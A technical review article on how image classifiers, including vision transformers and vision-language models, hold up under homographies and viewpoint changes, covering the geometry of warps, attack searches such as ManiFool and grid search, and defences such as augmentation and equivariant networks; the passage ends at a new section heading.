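# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers to homographies and changes of viewpoint

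## How a change of viewpoint transforms a flat object's image

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 30". Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when somebody alters the input to make it fail. Much of the research deals with small changes to pixel values, which leave every part of the picture where it was. A change of viewpoint moves the parts of the picture but, lighting aside, leaves their colours alone. It can also happen without an attacker. A car approaching a road sign gets a new view of it with every frame, as does a phone held at a slant over a printed page.

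With an ideal pinhole camera, a homography maps any photograph of a flat surface exactly onto any other photograph of the same surface. A homography is a projective transformation of the plane, described by a 3×3 matrix with eight free parameters. A warp of an image is a version that a program has redrawn through a homography or some other change of coordinates.

### The pinhole camera and the third coordinate

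A pinhole camera has a tiny hole instead of a lens. A photography textbook from MIT CSAIL explains that a sheet of paper in a lit room shows no picture because each point on it collects light from every object. A barrier with a hole lets only one ray reach each point on the paper, so an image forms.

Put the origin of the coordinates at the hole and let the third axis run along the viewing direction, so that a point of the scene has coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is its depth. Its pixel is then

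u = f·X/Z + x_c,  v = f·Y/Z + y_c,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (x_c, y_c) is the principal point, the pixel at which the viewing axis meets the image. The division by Z is what makes distant things small. Real lenses also bend straight lines a little. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, assume that the user knows this distortion and has removed it, which is the usual way to get back to the pinhole model.

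Division is awkward to combine with matrices. Homogeneous coordinates avoid the problem by representing the pixel (u, v) as (u, v, 1) and treating every multiple (su, sv, s) as the same point. Dividing by the third number recovers the pixel. The University of Amsterdam's lecture notes *Homogeneous Coordinates* give a simpler reason for the extra number: a 2×2 matrix always sends the origin to the origin, so it cannot shift an image sideways. For cameras, the third number can also hold the depth, so that the division by depth becomes one last step after an ordinary matrix product. The matrix K with rows (f, 0, x_c), (0, f, y_c) and (0, 0, 1) turns (X, Y, Z) into (fX + x_c·Z, fY + y_c·Z, Z), and dividing by the last entry gives the pixel above.

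A homography is any invertible 3×3 matrix H that acts on pixels in this way:

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃),
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃).

Multiplying all nine entries of the matrix by the same nonzero number doesn't change the homography, because the factor cancels in the division. That leaves eight free parameters, and h₃₃ is usually set to 1. MIT's *Homographies*, a chapter of a computer-vision textbook, defines a homography by its main property, which is that it maps straight lines to straight lines. It doesn't preserve angles or lengths, and parallel lines may converge after the transformation.

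### The matrix between two views

The homography between two photographs of a flat surface depends on the camera's position and orientation relative to the surface in each. A point x on the surface, in the first camera's coordinates, satisfies nᵀx + d = 0, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the surface. The signed distance from the first camera to the plane is d, which is positive when n points towards the camera's side. In the second camera's coordinates, the same point is x′ = Rx + t, where the 3×3 matrix R is the rotation between the two cameras and the vector t is the translation.

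For points on the plane, −nᵀx/d equals 1. One can therefore multiply t by it for free, which gives x′ = Rx − t·nᵀx/d = (R − t nᵀ/d)x. Two conversions remain: K⁻¹ turns a pixel of the first image into a ray, and K turns the result back into a pixel of the second. If the same camera took both pictures,

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

Durand and colleagues use this form. The documentation of OpenCV, a widely used open-source vision library, gives the same expression and includes a warning that the minus becomes a plus when the normal points the other way. This sign change often causes bugs when people copy the formula between programs.

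The formula doesn't contain the depth of individual points, so the plane's tilt and distance are enough, without a 3D model of the scene. The translation appears only as t/d, so moving one metre when the sign is five metres away changes the image exactly as moving four metres does when the sign is twenty metres away. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, the plane's tilt and distance drop out, and H = KRK⁻¹ holds for any scene, flat or not, which is why photographers can stitch a panorama from pictures taken on one spot. The formula fails when d is zero, because the camera is then in the plane of the sign and sees it edge-on. It also doesn't account for anything that comes between the camera and the surface as the view changes.

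How much perspective distortion appears in the image depends on the camera's motion and on the plane. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis only rotates the image. For a level camera above a road, Durand and colleagues work out that a sideways step shears the image of the road surface and a change of height stretches it vertically, while a step forward changes it in a more complex way than zooming. For a sign that faces the camera squarely, a step forward only zooms the image.

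### From translation to perspective

Homographies include the simpler transformations as special cases. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this hierarchy by how many corners of an image can be moved independently.

| Transformation | Free parameters | What the four corners may do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | All four shift by the same amount |
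| Translation with stretching | 4 | Two opposite corners move freely; the others complete a rectangle |
| Affine | 6 | Three corners move freely; the fourth completes a parallelogram |
| Projective (general homography) | 8 | All four move freely |

At the four-parameter level, textbooks often use a different transformation, which combines rotation, uniform scaling and a shift. An affine transformation is a homography whose matrix has bottom row (0, 0, 1), so the denominator is 1 everywhere and parallel lines stay parallel. All perspective effects come from the entries h₃₁ and h₃₂.

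The last row of the table also shows why four pairs of points determine a homography. Each pair, a point and the place it moves to, gives one equation for u′ and one for v′. Multiplying both sides by the denominator makes these equations linear in the unknown entries, so four pairs give eight linear equations in eight unknowns. They have a single solution as long as no three of the four points lie on a line.

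Affine maps are rare among homographies made by moving an image's corners at random. Liang and colleagues calculate that if each corner of a 299-pixel image moves at random by up to 30% of the image's side, the four corners form a parallelogram, which makes the map affine, about 14 times in a million. A camera's change of pose has only six parameters (three angles and three displacements), so a given camera in front of a given sign can reach only a six-dimensional part of the eight-dimensional family of homographies. Dragging corners freely on a screen will therefore produce warps that no position of that camera would. Unlike random corner movements, the viewpoints that occur on a road also tend to produce nearly affine maps.

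### A sign at 5 metres and at 20

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels points at the centre of a square sign 0.75 m wide. When the sign is face-on at 5 m, its image is 1,000 × 0.75 / 5 = 150 pixels wide. If the sign then turns 45° about its vertical axis, right edge towards the camera, each vertical edge is 0.265 m to the side of the centre. The right edge is also 0.265 m nearer than the centre and the left edge 0.265 m farther, which puts them at depths of 4.73 m and 5.27 m. Moving the camera around the sign at constant distance has the same effect.

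| | 5 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width face-on | 150 px | 37.5 px |
| Width after the turn | 106 px | 26.5 px |
| Height of the near edge | 158 px | 38.0 px |
| Height of the far edge | 142 px | 37.0 px |
| Near edge taller by | 11% | 2.7% |
| Largest error of an affine approximation at a corner | 5 px | 0.3 px |

The homography from the face-on view to the turned view, with pixels counted from the principal point, has the rows (0.707, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.000707, 0, 1). The matrix is the same at 5 m and 20 m. The entry 0.707 is the cosine of 45° and produces the narrowing, which is affine and does not change with distance. The perspective effect comes entirely from the entry −0.000707, which is minus the sine of 45° divided by the focal length, and its size depends on how many pixels the sign covers. The right edge of the face-on sign lies at u = 75 at 5 m, where the third row gives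 a denominator of 1 − 0.053, and at u = 18.75 at 20 m, where the denominator is 1 − 0.013.

Lecturers at Princeton University call the corresponding approximation weak perspective. It applies one magnification to the whole scene when the scene's depth is small compared with its distance from the camera. The turned sign is 0.53 m deep, which is about a tenth of its distance at 5 m and less than a thirtieth at 20 m. The error in pixels falls even faster, roughly with the square of the distance, because the sign's image also shrinks. Many classifiers then reduce the image further. At an input size of 32×32 pixels, common for traffic signs, the two edges differ by about three pixels at 5 m and by less than one at 20 m.

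So at road distances the warp is nearly affine, and a test that uses only affine transformations misses little of the distortion. It would miss much more at close range. If an A4 page, 21 cm wide, is turned by the same 45° and photographed from 30 cm, its near edge appears about 66% taller than its far edge.

### Resampling changes pixel values too

A homography moves coordinates, but a digital image has values only at whole pixels. If a program moved each pixel of the old image to its new position, some pixels in the new image would receive several values and others none. Programs therefore use inverse mapping. For each pixel in the new image, they apply H⁻¹ to find the corresponding position in the old image and read the value there.

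The point that a warped pixel maps back to usually falls between pixels of the original image. Bilinear interpolation averages the four pixels around that point, giving more weight to the closer ones. Durand and colleagues show a traffic-sign image in which pixel (34, 47) of the warped picture maps back to (34.4, 53.5). The two neighbours with first coordinate 34 each get a weight of 0.3, and the two with first coordinate 35 each get 0.2. As the camera turns sideways through ten degrees, the value of that one warped pixel goes from black through white to grey. A small, smooth camera motion thus produces jagged changes in the pixel values that the network receives.

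Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs fine detail, which is one reason finely patterned perturbations lose strength under a warp. Where H⁻¹ points outside the old image, the program fills the borders with black, a mirrored strip of the picture or a repeated edge, none of which a camera would have recorded. A warp only simulates a new photograph, whereas a real camera in the new position samples the surface afresh and, if it is closer, picks up detail that the old image never had.

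### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a classifier err. Most commonly, the attacker adds a perturbation, a pattern of changes to the pixel values, that is too faint for people to notice. Liang and colleagues, for instance, let each value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation can also be a visible change to the object itself, such as a sticker. In an adversarial warp, the attacker leaves the picture's content unaltered and chooses only a transformation that makes the classifier err.

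An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, while a black-box attacker can do neither. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of black-box attack in *GRAPHITE*, a study of attacks with stickers. In a score-based attack, the model returns its probabilities along with the label. In a hard-label attack, it returns only the top label, which is much harder to work with because most small changes leave the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose parameters they can read, in the hope that it will also fool the target.

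Access to the model matters less for warps than for perturbations, because a homography has only eight parameters to adjust, while a 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values. An attacker without gradients can try many warps.

### Three questions about warps and perturbations

The phrase "robust to changes of viewpoint" covers at least three questions, which researchers often treat as one. We write F for the classifier, x for an unaltered image with the correct label y, δ for a perturbation and t for a warp.

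1. Is there a warp t, within some stated range, for which F(t(x)) is no longer y? Nobody has added anything to the image.
2. Given a perturbation δ that already fools the classifier, does F(t(x + δ)) remain wrong after a particular warp?
3. Can somebody construct one δ for which F(t(x + δ)) is wrong over most of the warps in a range? Such a δ is a viewpoint-robust attack.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. A perturbation computed for a single frontal image may stop working after a slight turn, but that is not evidence against a perturbation optimised for turned views from the start. The range in the list also matters, because at a steep enough angle any sign shrinks to a line and an error is meaningless. Durand and colleagues count the images for which they can prove that no warp in a range changes the label. An image outside that count may still get the right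 label under every warp in the range, so the lack of a proof does not count as an error.

The order of operations in t(x + δ) also matters. Feng and colleagues add the sticker to the picture of the sign and then transform the sum, because a sticker lies in the plane of the sign and goes through the same homography as the lettering. Its position relative to the letters stays the same from any view, but its shape in pixels changes. With the camera in the example above, a sticker 10 cm wide spans 20 pixels face-on at 5 m, and 3.5 pixels at 20 m with the sign at 45°. An attacker who alters the image file after the photograph is taken produces t(x) + δ instead. The pattern then sits at fixed pixels, so moving the camera does not affect it, though any later warp of the file would. Liang and colleagues use this digital kind of perturbation. "Perspective-invariant" in their title refers to warps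 that they apply while computing the perturbation, so that it will carry over to other models, and they state that the viewpoint analogy serves "only as geometric motivation".

When a classifier errs on a perturbed and tilted image, the tilt alone may be to blame, so counting every such error as a success for the perturbation can inflate results. Feng and colleagues faced this problem when they applied their method for traffic signs to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They reduced the rotation about the vertical axis to 10° either way and dropped the changes of lighting, so that the classifier would still label the unaltered photographs correctly under more than half of the transformations on average. Reports of an attack's success rate over warps therefore need to include the clean image's error rate under the same warps.

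Studies define a successful attack differently. Liang and colleagues count any wrong label, while Feng and colleagues require one particular wrong label, chosen in advance, and report the share of sampled transformations that produce it. A tilt alone will seldom produce that label, so a high success rate is harder to reach under their definition and less likely to include errors caused only by the tilt.

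## Unaltered images misclassified after a warp, and training against it

A warp can make a classifier err without any added perturbation, and such warps were easy to find for the networks of the late 2010s. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a network that labelled 93% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they warped each photograph with the worst combination they could find of a rotation of up to 30° and a shift of up to three pixels.

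### The smallest warp and the worst warp

Some researchers fix a range of warps and search it for the worst one, the warp t of an image x that maximizes the loss L(F(t(x)), y), where F is the network and y is the correct label. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to y. Accuracy is then the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every warp tried, so a more thorough search can lower this accuracy but not raise it.

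Others set no range and look for the smallest warp that changes the label,

Δ(x) = min d(t) over all warps t with F(t(x)) ≠ F(x),

where d(t) is the size of the warp. The average of Δ over many images serves as a score for the network, and a higher score means that it takes a larger warp to change a typical label.

Every warped version of a picture is a point in the space of pixel values, and for homographies these points form an eight-dimensional surface. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) defines the size of a warp as the length of the shortest path along this surface from the original to the warped picture, divided by the original's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The warp's parameters are hard to combine into a single size because degrees, pixels and the tiny perspective entries h₃₁ and h₃₂ have no common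 unit. The pixel difference between the two pictures is also a poor measure, because once a thin pen stroke has moved clear of its old position, moving it further barely changes the difference.

Finding the shortest path takes too long when there are many parameters. Kanbak and colleagues therefore move straight towards the final warp in small steps and add up the pixel differences between successive images. This total lets them compare a rotation with a shear, but, as Engstrom and colleagues object, it is harder to interpret than an angle and a number of pixels.

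### ManiFool

ManiFool is the algorithm that Kanbak and colleagues use to find small label-changing warps. It requires white-box access, because it follows the network's gradients, and it works like this:

1. Choose a rival label. Compute how the gap between the current label's score and the rival's score responds to each pixel. Call this gradient ∇f.
2. Moving the pixels along −∇f would close the gap fastest, but it would alter each pixel separately, which no warp does. So project that direction onto the changes that a small warp can make. The matrix J has one column per warp parameter, which lists how every pixel responds to that parameter, and the projected step is u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f.
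3. Choose the step length that closes the gap most, and add a fraction of the previous step, which helps the search past dead ends.
4. Convert u into a transformation, H = exp(u₁G₁ + u₂G₂ + …), where the G's are fixed matrices, one for each parameter.
5. Warp the current picture with H. If the label has changed, stop and multiply all the steps together. Otherwise repeat from the new picture.

For projective transformations, step 4 needs eight 3×3 matrices G. Six generate the affine transformations, and the other two each have a single nonzero entry in the bottom row, where the perspective terms are. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, is always invertible, so every step of the search is a homography. For a classifier with many labels, ManiFool repeats the search for each of the most probable other labels and keeps the smallest warp it finds.

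Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, an earlier algorithm by Fawzi and Frossard that works through a grid of parameters, on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits. With rotation, scaling and shifts in both directions, ManiFool's average score was 1.26 and Manitest's was 1.25, and ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. With shifts alone, ManiFool's score was 1.68 and Manitest's was 1.54. ManiFool's warps were thus up to 9% larger than necessary, which makes a network look more stable than it is.

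They then ran ManiFool on pre-trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks, using 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In one case an affine warp too slight to notice changed AlexNet's label from sorrel (a horse) to basset (a dog). Within the VGG and ResNet families the deeper networks were more stable, though VGG-16 did better than the deeper ResNet-18. Kanbak and colleagues report scores for affine transformations and for the narrower set of rotations, uniform scalings and shifts, but only show examples for projective transformations. The missing projective scores matter more for a page photographed by a phone held over it than for a traffic sign.

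### Why trying warps beats following gradients

Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30° either way and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. These warps contain no perspective and are roughly what a camera produces when it rolls or turns slightly.

They compared three searches. The gradient search starts from a random warp and takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. "Worst of 10" draws ten random warps and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still labelled correctly. The networks are a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other datasets.

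| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random warp | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attack using 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random warp did. Trying ten random warps lowered it far more, and an attacker can do that without access to the model's internals.

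Gradient search works well for pixel perturbations, where most starting points lead to a similarly high loss. To find out why it fails for warps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The plots have many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The search has only three directions in which to leave a poor peak, compared with hundreds of thousands in pixel space. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a network may label a picture correctly at two angles and wrongly at one between them. Jagged pixel changes from resampling probably contribute to this.

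*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) later reported the same ranking. It also tried a finer grid of 7,500 warps, which lowered accuracy only slightly further, so a fairly coarse grid seems to find most of the errors in a three-parameter range.

ManiFool also follows gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues question how close it comes to finding the smallest warp that fools the classifier. The comparison with Manitest resolves this doubt for MNIST and warps with up to four parameters. Kanbak and colleagues did not make that comparison on ImageNet, where Manitest would have been too slow, so their ImageNet scores are best read as upper limits on stability.

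### From eight parameters to three

Grid search is impractical for a full homography, because ten values for each of the eight parameters already make 100 million warps. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, avoid this by searching only a three-parameter family of homographies.

Naderi and colleagues mark three points on the border of the image: one on the left edge two thirds of the way down, one on the top edge two thirds of the way across, and the bottom right corner. Each point can move straight towards the centre of the image. The factors α, β and γ, each between 0.2 and 1, set the fraction of its original distance from the centre that each point keeps. Three pairs of points don't determine a homography, so they add three more border points and place their destinations on the lines between the moved points, shifted by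 a pixel or two so that no three destinations line up. A library routine then fits a homography to the six pairs, generally only approximately, because they give twelve equations for eight unknowns.

The attack adjusts the three factors by gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. It also optimizes them against a second network trained to distinguish warped pictures from originals, which keeps the warps from becoming too unnatural. Naderi and colleagues call their method black-box, although gradients of the target's loss normally require white-box access. With only three factors, an attacker could estimate those gradients from queries.

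The following percentages of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were labeled correctly. "Equal factors" means all three factors take the average value the attack arrived at.

| Model | Unaltered | Equal factors | Random factors | Optimised factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.7 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 71.2 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.4 | 57.1 | 31.4 | 20.4 |

Uneven distortion does much more harm here than even distortion of the same average strength. Optimising the factors does 3 to 11 percentage points more damage than choosing them at random, which fits the finding that gradients are of limited use in this setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, random factors do more damage than optimised ones to one of the two networks. Naderi and colleagues also applied warps optimised for one ImageNet network to another, which left accuracy at 32%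 to 42%, and they present this as evidence of a black-box threat. Random factors reduce the same networks' accuracy to between 23% and 31%, so an attacker without access to the target would do better to draw warps at random.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 8.5% under the attack and to 13.7% under equal factors, so most of the drop came from shrinking the image inside a black frame.

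Eleven volunteers labelled 100 warped digits from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their majority vote matched the true label for 98% of the MNIST digits and 89% of the SVHN digits. Naderi and colleagues did not run this check on CIFAR or ImageNet pictures, and some of those warps may have made the object hard for people to recognise. The three factors are also not tied to a camera's position, so the family may include warps that no camera would produce.

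Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang give better evidence on perspective in *Beyond Lp Norms*. They tested 24 kinds of image change on ImageNet, from rotation to fog, using the worst of 50 random settings for each. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation fell from 68.4% to an average of 21.4%. Perspective and affine warps generally did more damage than the other geometric changes. The loss for perspective warps was also jagged, and gradient search had little success across the 24 kinds of change.

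### Black borders, cropping and blur

Rotating a picture within a fixed frame cuts off its corners and leaves black triangles in the frame. A network may be reacting to the missing content or to the triangles rather than to the rotation itself.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the first possibility by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that a warp never pushes anything out of the frame, and training new networks on these padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet figure is half what it was with cropping. Lost content therefore can't explain the errors.

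The borders themselves do have an effect. In another test on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with a mirrored strip of the picture. For a network with ordinary training this made little difference: the grid search left it with 5.4% with mirrored borders and 8.1% with black ones. But a network that had trained on rotated pictures with black borders scored 59.9% when the test pictures had black borders and only 40.6% when they had mirrored ones. Training with mirrored borders gave the reverse pattern. Such networks have partly learned to cope with the border, and nearly 20 points of their apparent robustness depend on meeting the same one again. Networks that had trained with both kinds did nearly as well as the specialised ones on each. (The fill matters again when researchers try to prove stability, which a later section takes up.)

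Neither test removes the blur from interpolation or shows the network what a camera would have seen beyond the edge of the original image. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) uses a cleaner procedure for shifts. It crops the photograph to its centre and then moves the crop window, so real content enters on one side as it leaves on the other. The same could be done for rotations and mild perspective changes if the original photograph is large enough.

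Low resolution is another reason to be cautious about the largest drops in accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues avoided MNIST and CIFAR-10 because even the smallest physical changes often distort such small images heavily. The fall from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 was measured on 32×32-pixel images. On ImageNet, the same kind of search left 31% of images correctly classified, which is still a large loss but tells us more about how classifiers would handle images from a modern camera.

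### Training on warped pictures

The obvious remedy is augmentation, which trains the network on a randomly warped version of each picture. A stricter version draws several warps of each picture (Engstrom and colleagues used ten) and trains on the one with the highest loss. With ten warps, each picture takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, which makes training about six times slower. At test time, they could also have the network label several slightly warped copies of the input, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and return the most frequent label. Each copy requires one more classification.

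| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| One random warp | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, with voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

Random augmentation achieves most of the possible improvement on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it raises accuracy under the grid search from 26% to 96%. On ImageNet it raises accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points and lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raises ImageNet accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs.

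Voting over warped copies of an image helps only if the network already classifies most of those copies correctly. On CIFAR-10, voting raised a standard network's accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 7.9% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%, because the network often misclassified the warped copies.

Sehwag and colleagues dispute the need for several warps. They found that training with one random warp per picture worked as well as training on the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation. A network trained on rotated pictures was 82.7% accurate on the worst of 50 rotations, compared with 50% for a network trained without augmentation.

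The two results are closer than they look, because Sehwag and colleagues made the comparison on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and with ten classes Engstrom and colleagues also found that random warps bring most of the gain. The starting points also differ, since the standard ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues had already trained on random crops, a kind of augmentation. Trained without crops, it scored 16.5% under the grid search, and random warps double that accuracy. With 1,000 classes, the extra nine warps seem to be worth the added computation, since they did better by 20 points in the only direct comparison.

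Training against one geometric change helps with others. On the ten-class subset, the network trained on rotations also gained an average of 21 points against the other geometric attacks. Sehwag and colleagues then trained a single ImageNet network on all 24 changes, choosing one at random for each image. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. Affine and perspective warps remained among the hardest to defend against.

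Kanbak and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on the small, label-changing affine warps that ManiFool finds. One extra pass through the data raised the network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, while random warps of comparable size raised it to 1.55. The network lost 0.6% of its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Naderi and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on a mixture of originals and their own three-factor warps. On digits warped with random factors between 0.6 and 1, it labelled 93.6% correctly, against 65.5% for a network trained only on originals. Because the test used random warps, it doesn't show how well the trained network would withstand a new search for the worst one. Researchers apply the same idea to camera positions around solid objects, as a later section explains.

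### Resistance to pixel perturbations doesn't carry over

Engstrom and colleagues also ran their grid search on networks trained on adversarial perturbations that changed each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. On MNIST, the search reduced such a network's accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for a standard network. Shifts alone reduced it to 34%, compared with 90% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 6.0% accuracy under the search, compared with 2.8% for the standard one, but was 12 points less accurate on unaltered images. Combining pixel perturbations with the grid search lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

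Training against physical changes does not protect against pixel perturbations either. Sehwag and colleagues found that a network trained against all 24 physical changes classified no images correctly once an attacker could alter each pixel value by 2 on a scale of 255. But when they added pixel perturbations to the training mixture, the network reached 64% accuracy against that attack and lost only 1% to 5% of its robustness to physical changes.

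This makes sense because the two kinds of training target different changes to an image. A rotation of a few degrees looks minor to a person, but it changes pixel values along every edge by far more than 2 or even 16 steps, so a guarantee that covers only small changes to each pixel doesn't apply.

### Networks built to respond consistently to homographies

Augmentation trains a network to handle warps by showing it examples. A network can also be designed to handle them, as convolutional networks are for shifts. A convolution slides a small filter across the picture and records how well it matches at each position, so if the picture shifts, the record shifts with it. This property is called equivariance. A final step that keeps only the strongest match then gives the same answer wherever the object is, which is called invariance.

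MacDonald, Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021), in *Enabling Equivariance for Arbitrary Lie Groups*, extend the idea from shifts to homographies. Their first layer compares the picture f with a filter ψ that has itself gone through a homography u:

(f ∗ ψ)(u) = ∫ f(x) · ψ(u⁻¹x) · det(Du⁻¹(x)) dx.

The output is a function of the homography u, not of position in the picture. The determinant measures how much u⁻¹ stretches or shrinks the area around the point x. Shifts and rotations preserve area, so for them it equals 1 and can be left out. MacDonald and colleagues prove that without the determinant, equivariance fails for any transformation that changes areas, as most homographies do. A second layer performs a similar operation on the homographies themselves, and the last layer takes the maximum over a set of homographies near the identity.

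A computer can't evaluate every homography, so the network samples a random set, typically 100, from a distribution that treats all regions of the group evenly. MacDonald and colleagues trained it on ordinary upright MNIST digits and tested it on homNIST, which they made by applying 32 random homographies to each MNIST test digit. None of the networks in the table was trained on warped digits.

| Network | Accuracy on homNIST | Parameters |
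|---|---|---|
| Homography-convolutional | 95.7% | 376,000 |
| Capsule network with built-in equivariance | 84.7% | 235,000 |
| Convolutional network equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections | 82.5% | 7.07 million |
| Original capsule network | 75.0% | 8.1 million |

(Capsule networks group their units so that each group can represent an object's pose as well as its presence.)

The main drawback is the amount of computation. If every layer samples N homographies, a straightforward implementation with L layers needs N^L evaluations, which is 10,000 for two layers with 100 samples each. Smaller samples save time, and accuracy was still 92.2% with 25 per convolution, but it fell to 36.3% with one. The mathematical guarantee holds only for an ideal network without sampling, and only for warps in some neighbourhood of the identity. In the actual network, the first layer had an equivariance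 error of about 7%.

High average accuracy on homNIST does not establish that a network is accurate under the worst homographies. The dataset contains random homographies, and MacDonald and colleagues kept their affine part mild so that digits would not run off the edge. Engstrom and colleagues found a large gap between random and worst-case transformations on MNIST, where their plain network scored 94% under random rotations and shifts but 26% under the worst ones.

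*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) tests worst-case rotations and reports that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Later work on homographies has moved towards a different task, estimating the homography itself, which *Warped Convolutional Networks* (2022) does with group convolutions. For photographs of ordinary size, these studies report nothing comparable to the homNIST result, and augmentation is for now the more practical remedy.

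### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The networks so far are all convolutional or capsule networks, but many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. A positional encoding gives the network each patch's position. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) identifies this encoding as the reason exact equivariance to rotation is difficult for transformers, and proposes the weaker requirement that a small rotation should change the encoding only a little.

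Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the weakness persists in transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* searches for the worst shift against four transformer designs, including the original vision transformer and Swin, and finds that a redesign that avoids sampling errors is more stable than all four. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests how well DINOv2, a widely used pre-trained transformer, outlines objects. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines, was 0.762 on upright pictures and 0.760 after a shift that wraps around the edges. After a quarter turn, the score was 0.456, even though the test turned the network's features back before using them. This is only indirect evidence about small tilts, because a quarter turn is far outside the range that Engstrom and colleagues allowed and outlining isn't classification.

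Newer remedies follow earlier approaches. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a training term based on attributions, which are maps of the pixels a label depends on. A mid-sized vision transformer trained with this term reached 82.6% on ImageNet and did better than rival training methods under cropping shifts, rotation, affine warps and scaling. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) adds a module inside the transformer to estimate rotation and scale separately, within set limits.

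Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have trained on far more varied images, but geometric distortions still make them less accurate. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) under 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. The largest losses, up to 34 percentage points, came from resampling and geometric distortions such as elastic stretching. Mild spatial distortions often did more harm than changes of colour or brightness that looked much worse.

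According to *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many vision-language models can read text both upright and upside down, which older classifiers would have struggled to do without training for it. But the models can't reliably predict from the upright text how it will look upside down. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one character was a rotated copy of another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, tended to name a familiar Latin letter before confirming the rotation. With Gujarati characters it had to compare the shapes, and its performance dropped. Familiarity with the content seems to compensate for weak geometric reasoning, which would help more with a stop sign or a printed word than with an unfamiliar symbol.

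Apart from *Alias-Free ViT*, which covers shifts, these studies apply transformations chosen in advance and don't search for the worst one. Searching for the worst one lowered the older networks' accuracy on ImageNet from 63% to 31%, so the new benchmarks probably understate how far an attacker could lower accuracy by choosing the view.

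## Why ordinary perturbations fail when the view changes

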